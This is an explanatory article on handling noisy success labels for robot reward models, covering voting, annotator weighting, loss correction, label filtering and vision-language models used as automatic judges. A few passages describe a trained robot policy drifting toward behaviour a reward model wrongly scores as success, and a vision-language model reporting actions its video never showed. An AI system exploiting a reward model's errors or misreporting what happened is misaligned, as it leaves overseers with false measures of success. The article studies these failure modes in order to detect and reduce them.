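The button for marking an episode unclear is probably more useful if annotators also say why it is unclear. The remedy is another camera if the gripper blocked the view, or another labeling rule if the instruction was vague. Deleting unclear episodes leaves the reward model untrained on cases it will still have to score, because the robot will go on producing them.

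### What a vote can fix

Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of mislabelling any episode, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The improvement is much smaller if annotators do no better than chance on some episodes. For example, they might be wrong half the time on a tenth of episodes and 5.6% of the time on the rest, which still gives an average error of 10%.

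| Labels per episode | Same 10% error everywhere | One episode in ten is a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The coin flips add five percentage points to the error rate however many people vote. When most annotators make the same mistake, voting makes the label more likely to be wrong. For example, if a gear slips off behind the gripper and 60% of annotators miss it, a majority vote of three will be wrong 65% of the time and a majority vote of five 68% of the time.

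Votes can still show which episodes need review. With three annotators and the coin-flip pattern, about 22 episodes in 100 will get a split vote, and these include nearly four-fifths of the episodes that the majority labels wrongly. A team could send only the split votes to senior reviewers, as Sun and colleagues did.

Treating the majority label as correct can penalise an annotator who is right. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of annotation costs, calls responses that differ from the majority vote "minority reports" and considers how to cancel assignments that a model predicts will turn out badly. If only one of three annotators notices the slipped gear, that annotator's correct label is the minority report.

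### More episodes or more labels?

Research on text and images mostly favours labelling more examples once each over labelling fewer examples several times. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared methods using 12,000 labels each. Models trained on 12,000 examples with one label each always did better than models trained on 4,000 examples with three. They averaged 81.5 against 80.4 for recognising offensive statements, and 58.7 against 56.9 for deciding whether one sentence implies another.

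*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives a threshold for choosing between one label per example and several. With enough labels in total, one per example is best if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. The calculation assumes two equally common classes and equally reliable annotators whose errors don't depend on the example. In the paper's experiments with a fixed budget, single labels worked best even with much less reliable annotators, provided that the training method estimated each annotator's reliability. When most of the simulated annotators were guessing, a more standard method did better with up to five labels per image.

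*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which had people mark objects in images, found that repeated labels didn't always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget was small.

These comparisons assume that another unlabelled example costs nothing. That was true for Cabi and colleagues once they had stored 400 hours of recordings, but many teams have to pay for robot time and for someone to reset the scene. The following example uses an invented price of $0.50 per label and a budget of $3,500, and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly.

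A rough rule for random flips is that n labels with error rate e are worth about n × (1 − 2e)² correct ones.

| Cost of recording an episode | Labels per episode | Episodes | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One | 7,000 | 4,480 |
| Nothing | Three | 2,333 | 2,079 |
| $3 | One | 1,000 | 640 |
| $3 | Three | 778 | 693 |

If recordings are free, single labels are worth more than twice as much as three labels per recording. At $3 per recording, three labels are slightly better. That advantage disappears if the errors follow the coin-flip pattern, because voting doesn't make random labels more accurate. Applying the rule separately to clear and ambiguous episodes gives about 711 for single labels and 675 for three.

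One label per episode is a sensible default for training data. Three are worth considering when recording an episode costs several times as much as labelling it and most label errors are careless mistakes. Label errors in test episodes distort every accuracy figure, so those episodes warrant several labels each and a review of any disagreements between labellers.

A labelling budget can be spent unevenly. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) studies datasets in which some examples get one label and others get many. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst. This raised the two average scores from 81.5 to 81.6 and from 58.7 to 59.1. There was little room for improvement, since 12,000 examples with the best available labels reached only 82.0 and 59.6.

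When a robot rarely succeeds, the success labels are the best ones to double-check. In the example from the first section, the robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts and annotators mislabel 5% of attempts, so half of the 9.5 recorded successes are false. If a second annotator checks those 9.5 and the team keeps only the ones both annotators pass, about 95% of the remaining successes will be genuine. This adds fewer than 10 labels per 100 attempts. The check relies on the two annotators making independent mistakes, so it won't help with the slipped gear.

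### Weighing annotators by their record

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' error rates and the true labels together, without any trusted answers. As Khetan and colleagues describe it, the method alternates between the two estimates. For success labels, the steps are:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at whether each episode succeeded.
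2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guesses to estimate that person's false-failure and false-success rates. Estimate the overall share of successes too.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each episode succeeded.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 multiplies the overall share of successes by each annotator's probability of giving their label to a successful episode. It repeats the calculation for failure, then divides the success figure by the sum of the two.

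Suppose half of all episodes succeed. Annotator A is right 95% of the time, while B and C are right 60% of the time. A marks an episode as a failure, and B and C mark it as a success:

success: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009

failure: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076

The probability of success is 0.009 ÷ 0.085, or about 11%, although the majority voted for success.

The method also accounts for how strict or lenient each annotator is. If an annotator labels 40% of failures as successes but only 2% of successes as failures, their success label multiplies the odds that the attempt succeeded by about 2.5, while their failure label divides those odds by 30.

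The method needs several labels per episode. With only one, every annotator agrees with the "majority" and appears perfect. Most Playhouse episodes had a single label, so they would provide no information about which annotators were reliable.

Khetan and colleagues get around this by training a model on the raw labels and using its predictions as the guesses in step 2. A careful annotator should agree with the model more often than a careless one, if both have labelled enough examples. The team then recalculates the probabilities and retrains the model. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

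The gain on real annotations was modest. Khetan and colleagues trained models to list the objects in photographs, using about nine people's labels for each image, and measured their F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections. Majority voting scored 0.433, Dawid and Skene's method 0.447 and the version with a trained model 0.451. A model trained on the dataset's final labels scored 0.512, so the best of the three methods closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the final labels.

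Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that an annotator's error rate is the same for every episode with the same true outcome. If two of three annotators regularly miss a gear slipping behind the gripper, the method will rate the third, who notices it, as less accurate. Its estimates still usefully supplement reference episodes, and a team can calculate them later if it records who gave each label.

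### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate e is known, a team can change the loss so that wrong labels cancel out on average. Khetan and colleagues trace this idea to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues. When both kinds of error are equally common, the formula is:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the flipped label) ÷ (1 − 2e)

Suppose the label error rate e is 10% and the model gives a successful episode a score of 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.11 with a success label and 2.30 with a failure label. The corrected losses are −0.17 and 2.58. Since nine labels in ten are correct, the corrected losses average 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with perfect labels.

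The cancellation works only on average, so it can fail on a small dataset. As the model's score for an episode with a success label approaches 1, the loss on the flipped label grows without limit. Subtracting it pushes the corrected loss towards minus infinity, so a network can keep lowering its loss by memorising individual labels. The correction also becomes unstable at high flip rates, because dividing by 1 − 2e multiplies the result by 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and by 10 when 45% are. Khetan and colleagues avoid the subtraction by weighting the losses for success and failure by the probability of each, which is never negative.

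A wrong estimate of the error rate e also distorts the scores. If the true rate is 10% and the team assumes 5%, the model learns to score certain successes at 0.94 instead of 1. If the team assumes 20%, training pushes the score to 1 for any group of similar episodes with a true success chance above about 88%, which hides real uncertainty. Such mistakes are easy to make because an annotator who mislabels 10 of 100 reference episodes could have a true error rate from roughly 5% to 18%.

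The correction is least useful when the flip rate varies between episodes. In the earlier example, a tenth of episodes had a 40% chance of a wrong label and the rest had 1%. With e set to the average, 4.9%, the correction raises the score for a hard success only from 0.60 to 0.61, and it overcorrects easy episodes. If 60% of annotators label the slipped gear a success, its score also rises to 0.61, which is further from the correct value.

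Pan and colleagues criticise existing corrections for assuming a uniform error rate, and a recent experiment with language models supports them. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped preferences according to response length. Once the flip rate reached 20%, a method that models label noise explicitly did worse than the same kind of training with no correction. Their own method makes a small, unfavourable change to the model and gives less weight to the comparisons whose preference weakens most. It got worse only gradually as the flip rate rose. In a separate test with 20% random flips, the two noise-tolerant methods scored almost the same.

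A related correction, which adjusts for estimates of how often one label is mistaken for another, scored about the same as no correction on Chen and colleagues' text tasks (81.2 and 58.8, compared with 81.5 and 58.7). Christiano and colleagues use a simple correction of this kind for preferences, which allows for some answers being random.

### Filtering suspect labels

Filtering removes labels that conflict strongly with what the model has learned from the others. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, sorts preference labels into three groups at each training step:

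- It keeps a label if the loss on it is below a moving threshold.
- It reverses the label if the loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives the recorded answer a probability below 0.1%.
- It leaves out everything in between.

The threshold is

−ln(ρ) + 0.5 × ρ + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the method accepted as correct at the previous update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is looser at first. For example, if ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85, so RIME would exclude labels to which the model gives a probability below about 2% at first and below about 6% later.

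Filtering worked best in the most direct comparison on simulated robot tasks. Cheng and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and added different precautions to PEBBLE:

| Precaution | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Button pressing | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Soften every label equally | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Cap the loss on each label | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
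| Drop the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The results varied widely between runs, so the small gaps on two of the tasks between RIME and dropping high-loss labels are weak evidence that either method is better. Both did much better than training with no precaution.

RIME also first trains the reward model on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, because an untrained model can't identify suspicious labels. Without this step, the two-legged walking score fell from 741 to 457. RIME still needed more labels despite its filtering. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the number of comparisons raised its success rate at button pressing from 39% to 80%.

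Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no robotics background make 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers conflicted with a hand-written reward, but the agent trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips. If those conflicts were random errors, the 100 answers would be worth about four correct ones by the rough rule used earlier. It seems more likely that many conflicts involved close comparisons, or that the hand-written reward didn't match the students' idea of a good backflip.

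Filtering is riskier when success is rare. A model that has seen 95 failures for every 5 successes may first learn to predict failure every time, which would give the correct success labels the highest losses. Deleting or reversing those labels would remove the examples the robot most needs. It is safer to send them to an annotator, as Chen and colleagues did with their suspect labels.

Pan and colleagues' method for language reward models searches for labels that conflict with the model's predictions on similar examples. It matches a chosen share of the data to those predictions and leaves out the labels that fit worst. Pan and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods. Like Cleanlab, it would miss a mistake that annotators make on all similar episodes.

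### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label keeps the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote, which a majority vote discards. If two of three annotators mark a success, the training target is 0.67, and the cross-entropy loss is two-thirds of the loss for a success label plus one-third of the loss for a failure label.

In Khetan and colleagues' image experiments, models trained on vote shares did much better than models trained on the majority's choice when most of the simulated annotators were guessing. No comparable test on robot success labels is available. The softening in Cheng and colleagues' table was a different method, because it moved every label by the same amount and so gave no information about which labels were doubtful.

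Soft labels can affect what the robot aims for. Suppose two-thirds of annotators accept a tissue roll on the rim of the tub and all of them accept one inside it. The robot then receives a reward of 0.67 for the rim and 1 for the inside. If it can place the roll on the rim every time but inside only 60% of the time, with no reward when it misses, it will learn to place the roll on the rim. If the task definition requires the roll to be inside, a written rule is better than a soft label.

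An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Where their scores differ, the team can lower the reward or ask for more labels. Cheng and colleagues used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, but they did this for every method they tested, so their results don't show how much it helped. If all the models were trained on labels from annotators who missed the slipped gear, they will probably all give the slipped gear a high score, so agreement within an ensemble isn't evidence that the labels are right.

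### Auditing high scores

After training, a team can check for errors by having people watch new episodes that the reward model scored highly. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate detector and a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, 100 attempts produce 14 success scores, of which 9.5 are false. An annotator would find a false success after watching one or two high-scoring episodes, but would have to watch about 170 low-scoring episodes to find a missed success.

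A small audit can find a common exploit. If one in ten high-scoring episodes shows the same failure, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Even if a sample of 100 contains no false successes, the true rate of false successes could be as high as about 3%. Annotators should watch the sampled episodes without seeing the scores, since a high score may influence their judgement.

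The evidence for relabelling in robotics comes mainly from Cabi and colleagues' sketching project. They didn't compare their corrective sketches with the same number of sketches of randomly chosen episodes, so the benefit of choosing high-scoring episodes is plausible but unmeasured.

Relabelling the new episodes may not be enough if annotators made the same mistake in the original data. Suppose the training set contains 200 episodes in which the robot holds the toy above the towel, 120 of them labelled as successes. Adding 30 new episodes labelled as failures reduces the share of success labels from 60% to 52%, so the model is still trained more often to score hovering as a success than as a failure. The team also has to find and correct the old labels, and change the written rule if it misled the annotators.

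## Can vision-language models replace the annotators?

Auditing a reward model's high scores still requires someone to watch the episodes. Vision-language models take video and text as input, so researchers have tried using them for this. Some train a model on human labels and let it judge new episodes. Others have a model write the labels and ask people to check some of them. The cheapest approach is to ask a general-purpose model, with no training on robot labels, whether the robot did the task. All three still need some human labels, if only to measure how often the model is wrong.

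### Training on human labels

Without further training, Flamingo's accuracy on Playhouse episodes was close to chance. Du and colleagues then trained it on human success labels and compared it with detectors that other teams had built for each setting. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the gear results averaged over three gear sizes.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Flamingo trained on labels |
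|---|---|---|
| Playhouse, new episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Playhouse, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Playhouse, new tasks and agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Inserting gears, usual camera | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Inserting gears, new camera | 60.7% | 90.2% |
| Inserting gears, extra objects | 81.9% | 94.1% |
| Removing gears, usual camera | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| Removing gears, new camera | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Removing gears, extra objects | 93.3% | 83.6% |

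Human annotators' balanced accuracy in the Playhouse was about 88%, because they sometimes disagreed with each other. On familiar tasks, both detectors came fairly close to that. On new tasks, Flamingo did better than chance but was still almost 30 points below the annotators. These tasks included hitting a candle with a pillow, when no training instruction had used the word "hit", and arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles.

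With a new camera, Flamingo judged insertion better than the purpose-built detectors for all three gear sizes, including the large gear described earlier. It was much worse at judging removal, and the purpose-built detectors did better on removal when the scene contained extra objects. Du and colleagues suggest this is because they trained one model on all six tasks, with five times as much data for insertion as for removal.

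The figures for the usual camera are probably too high, because at most 2,076 of the 50,000 to 60,000 episodes per task in that test were new to the detectors. Some of the drop with the new camera may therefore come from testing on new episodes rather than from the new view.

This approach can save relabelling when the scene changes, but it does little to reduce the initial labelling, because people labelled every episode that Flamingo learned from.

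### Letting a model write the labels

*RoboReward* has 45,072 training examples, each with a video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. People scored 7,337 of them, about 16%. Those examples came from RoboArena, where evaluators had already graded robots' attempts from 0 to 100, and *RoboReward* converted the grades to its five levels.

The rest came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. The team assumed that each demonstration it used showed a success and gave it a score of 5. That assumption isn't always safe, since about 15% of demonstrations in the reward-sketching project ended with the task unfinished.

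To get lower scores from successful videos, the team kept the video and changed the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini uses the description to plan new tasks for which the same video would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model from Alibaba, writes an instruction for each score.
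4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the frames and the scoring rules. If they are inconsistent, the software tries again.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if the instruction was to clean the pot. The team also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction, so the task appeared unfinished. GPT-5 mini checked those scores too.

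People checked only the test set. *RoboReward* accepts that some training labels are wrong, but argues that the automatic checks removed many errors and that the human scores from RoboArena helped to anchor the remaining labels. Cost is another obvious reason to limit human checking. At 1.5 minutes per example and the wage assumed earlier, checking the training set would take about 1,130 hours and cost $22,500. Checking the 2,831 examples in the final test set would take 71 hours and cost $1,400, although the annotators also checked examples that didn't make the final set.

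A single annotator confirmed or rejected the proposed score for each test example. The screen also showed GPT-5 mini's reasons for approving the score, which made the check even less independent. *RoboReward* doesn't report how many examples the annotators rejected, which would have been very useful to know because the same process produced most of the training labels. The training labels are probably quite good if annotators rejected 3% of the test examples, but the training set contains thousands of wrong scores if they rejected 30%.

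The team's own experiments raise doubts about how much the manufactured failures help with real ones. It trained the smaller of its two reward models with and without them:

| Training data | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 levels | 0.806 levels |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

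Training on manufactured failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no real difference on RoboArena, where robots had failed by themselves and people had scored them. The team explains that RoboArena covers only one kind of robot, so a model trained on its failures alone can't handle the others. This is plausible, but the rest of the benchmark also contains failures the team manufactured in the same way, so the model may partly have learned which failures GPT-5 mini scores as a 2 or a 3.

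GPT-5 mini, which came second of 22 models on the benchmark, seems to have an advantage on labels it helped to make. On the parts from Open X-Embodiment, its average error was 0.683 levels, compared with 0.894 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no reward training. On RoboArena, the Qwen model was slightly better, at 0.847 against 0.862. This is only weak evidence, because GPT-5 mini also beat OpenAI's larger GPT-5 on both parts. All the general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

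### Asking a model without training it

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gets its reward from a general-purpose model with no reward training. The software gives the model a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then prompts it to judge whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word. The team chose this method because open models are often poor at writing a number such as "70% complete", even when they can tell roughly what is happening.

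On 150 successful episodes, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score clearly depends on the instruction, but 19% is very low for a task the robot completed. The scores are useful for ranking episodes, but a team would have to find a suitable cutoff before using them as success labels.

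Chen and colleagues combined two scores to detect success. One measures how much a vision-language model's preference for "True" over "False" grows between the start and end of the video. The other measures its preference for "Yes" over "No" when asked about the whole video. The best version used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. On 279 episodes, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for the success output of Robometer, a model trained on robot data.

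ROC-AUC measures how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of successes a detector accepts against the share of failures it accepts, for every possible cutoff.

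The test had 150 successes and 129 failures, which makes 19,350 pairs of one success and one failure. A ROC-AUC of 0.965 means that the failure scored higher than the success in about 680 of those pairs, compared with about 1,350 for Robometer.

With so few episodes, the difference is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.94 to 0.99 for Qwen3-VL and 0.90 to 0.96 for Robometer. The ranges overlap, but a direct comparison on the same episodes would be more precise. The smaller, eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.939, about the same as Robometer. The test is good evidence that an untrained model can usually tell these successes from these failures, but not that it is better than a trained one.

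Another reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues call the test set "cleaned" without explaining how they cleaned it. Their collection of failed attempts has 156 episodes, 27 more than the test used. They describe that collection as a mixture of failures and successes, so they may have removed only the successes. But if they removed unclear episodes, the test became easier than ordinary labelling.

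Second, the successes and failures mostly come from different tasks. The successes cover 22 tasks and the failures cover 23, with only six in common. A model that tends to score certain tasks higher could therefore look better or worse at recognising success than it is. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

Third, the team chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. Qwen3-VL had no reward training, but the team still needed episodes with known outcomes to make this choice.

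Even a model with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 makes many errors when success is rare. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that accepts 90% of successes would also accept about 10% of failures. This matches the 90% detector described earlier. For a robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only about a third of the successes it marked were genuine. With a ROC-AUC of 0.930, a cutoff that accepts 90% of successes would accept 21% of failures, and fewer than a fifth of the same robot's marked successes would be genuine.

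### Checking robots as they work

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* tested a general-purpose model in a more practical setting. Its system, Thea, breaks household tasks into steps and checks the result of each one before continuing. The checker, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, receives the current camera images and a description of what the scene should look like after the step. It doesn't receive the reasoning of the model that controls the robot, so that reasoning can't lead it to mark a failed step as successful.

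The team collected 90 moments from three kinds of robot. A third of the moments came after a success, a third after a failure, and a third while the robot was still working. Two annotators independently labelled each moment after watching the complete recording, then replayed and discussed it to settle any disagreements.

| True state | Judged correctly | Wrongly judged a success |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 of 30 | – |
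| Failure | 28 of 30 | 2 |
| Still working | 26 of 30 | 4 |

The checker's overall accuracy was 93.3%, but all six errors were false successes. It made them on 10% of the 60 moments at which the task wasn't done, though the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. It made no errors on successes, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

The annotators saw how each recording continued, which is a sensible way to get reliable labels but gave them more information than the checker had. Some of the checker's errors may therefore come from its limited view, and a person who saw only the same images might have made them too. The published results don't include a human score on those images alone, or how often the two annotators agreed before their discussion.

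### When every label has the same mistake

A model can apply one set of rules to every episode, which is an advantage over a group of annotators with different standards. *RoboReward*'s instructions to GPT-5 mini cover many details that annotators might decide differently. "Left" means the robot's left if its base is visible, and the camera's left otherwise. Sliding an object doesn't count as picking it up. Failing to release an object at the end is a minor error if the object is in the right place.

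The same consistency makes a bad rule or a blind spot more damaging. Suppose 20 annotators share 10,000 episodes equally, and in 300 of them the robot holds a toy above a towel without letting go. If one annotator labels this a success, about 15 of the 300 labels will be wrong, and a reward model trained on the labels would give these episodes a score of about 0.05. If a vision-language model labels everything and makes the same mistake, all 300 labels will be wrong, and the reward model would give these episodes a score close to 1.

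The mistake is also harder to find. A second person would usually disagree with the lenient annotator, but the same model would probably give the same answer again. Liang and colleagues warn that models trained on another model's labels can inherit its errors. When two related models agree, this may only show that they share a bias. *RoboReward*'s labels carry this risk because GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the failures and checked the results. If it misidentified an object in the first step, it could easily have done so again in the last.

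A model's judgements are only consistent if the prompt stays the same. When Chen and colleagues put the same question in the format that chatbots use, the rank correlation between the smaller Qwen3-VL's scores and the order of events fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Changing the model version could have a similar effect, so a team that labels data over several months should keep the model and prompt fixed, or relabel some old episodes after each change.

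### Contact, hidden views and lost progress

These models can easily miss the small physical details that often decide whether a robot succeeded. GPT-5 mini received one frame per second when it checked *RoboReward*'s labels, and a gripper can touch a handle, slip and move away between two frames. More frames would help with this, but they wouldn't help a model detect a gap between a gear and its shaft that is too small for it to see. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be unreliable for small objects and precise alignment.

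Models also report events that usually happen but that the video doesn't show. *RoboReward* includes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's descriptions of the two drawer videos that it had scored wrongly. For the failed attempt, the model described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box. For the successful one, its description ended with the gripper "ready to grasp". It described the objects on the table accurately in both cases, so a quick check of its scene understanding would not have revealed the problem.

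The broadest evidence comes from the survey by Liang and colleagues, who tested 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots. They looked for four situations in which appearances can be misleading:

- The robot makes the right movement, but it has no effect.
- The robot puts the object in the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
- The robot achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the outcome.

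The best evaluators ranked complete attempts well enough to select or filter recordings. Scores for individual moments were less reliable because they tended to rise during an attempt even when the task wasn't advancing. The *RoboReward* models were good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress, probably because they were trained to grade only the end of an episode. Another evaluator, Robo-Dopamine, detected fewer than half of the cases in which progress fell. None of the 27 evaluators gave any signal when the decisive view was missing.

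A vision-language model that ranks whole attempts well can remove obvious failures from a collection of demonstrations, where an occasional error does limited harm. Using the same model to provide training rewards is riskier, because the policy will move towards any behaviour the model wrongly accepts as success.

### How many human labels are still needed?

Models can cost more than people. In Cao and colleagues' study, having GPT-6 Astra score every second of a recording cost far more than human marking would at the assumed wage, although each score cost only about 11 cents. If one verdict on a whole episode also costs about 11 cents, the model is cheaper than a person who spends 1.5 minutes on it, which costs 50 cents. An open model on a team's own computers could cost less. The *RoboReward* team considered its own labelling process too slow and complicated to run while a robot trains,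 so it used the labels to train a smaller model.

A fairly small number of human labels can correct an overall success rate. Suppose a model labels 10,000 episodes and marks 3,000 as successes. People then check 100 of those and 100 of the other 7,000, and find 12 false successes and 4 missed ones. The estimated number of true successes is

3,000 × 0.88 + 7,000 × 0.04 = 2,920

The check takes five hours and costs $100, compared with 250 hours and $5,000 for labelling everything by hand. The total is close to the model's original count because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But about 640 individual labels are still wrong, and the check identifies only 16 of them. This may be good enough for reporting how often a robot succeeds, but to train a reward model, the team would need to know what the 12 false successes have in common.

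A team has to check a model on its own recordings because accuracy varies widely between robots. The larger *RoboReward* model had an average error of 0.665 levels on the whole benchmark but 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one dataset to 1.366 on another.

Public benchmarks are becoming larger and more varied. Liang and colleagues list 13 of them. FailBench tests yes-or-no success detection on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and RoboRMBench tests whether rewording an instruction changes the score. They compare the benchmarks on natural failures, lost progress and missing views, but not on how often people agree about the same recordings.

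It is hard to judge whether a model can replace an annotator without knowing how often annotators agree with each other. Two people agreed on 95.4% of the simulated attempts in *PROVE*, so a model that matched either of them 93% of the time would be nearly as consistent as a second person. If a model matched people 93% of the time on recordings where they agree with each other only 83% of the time, the result would need explaining. The model might be predicting the majority view very well, or the annotators might have seen its answers before giving their own.
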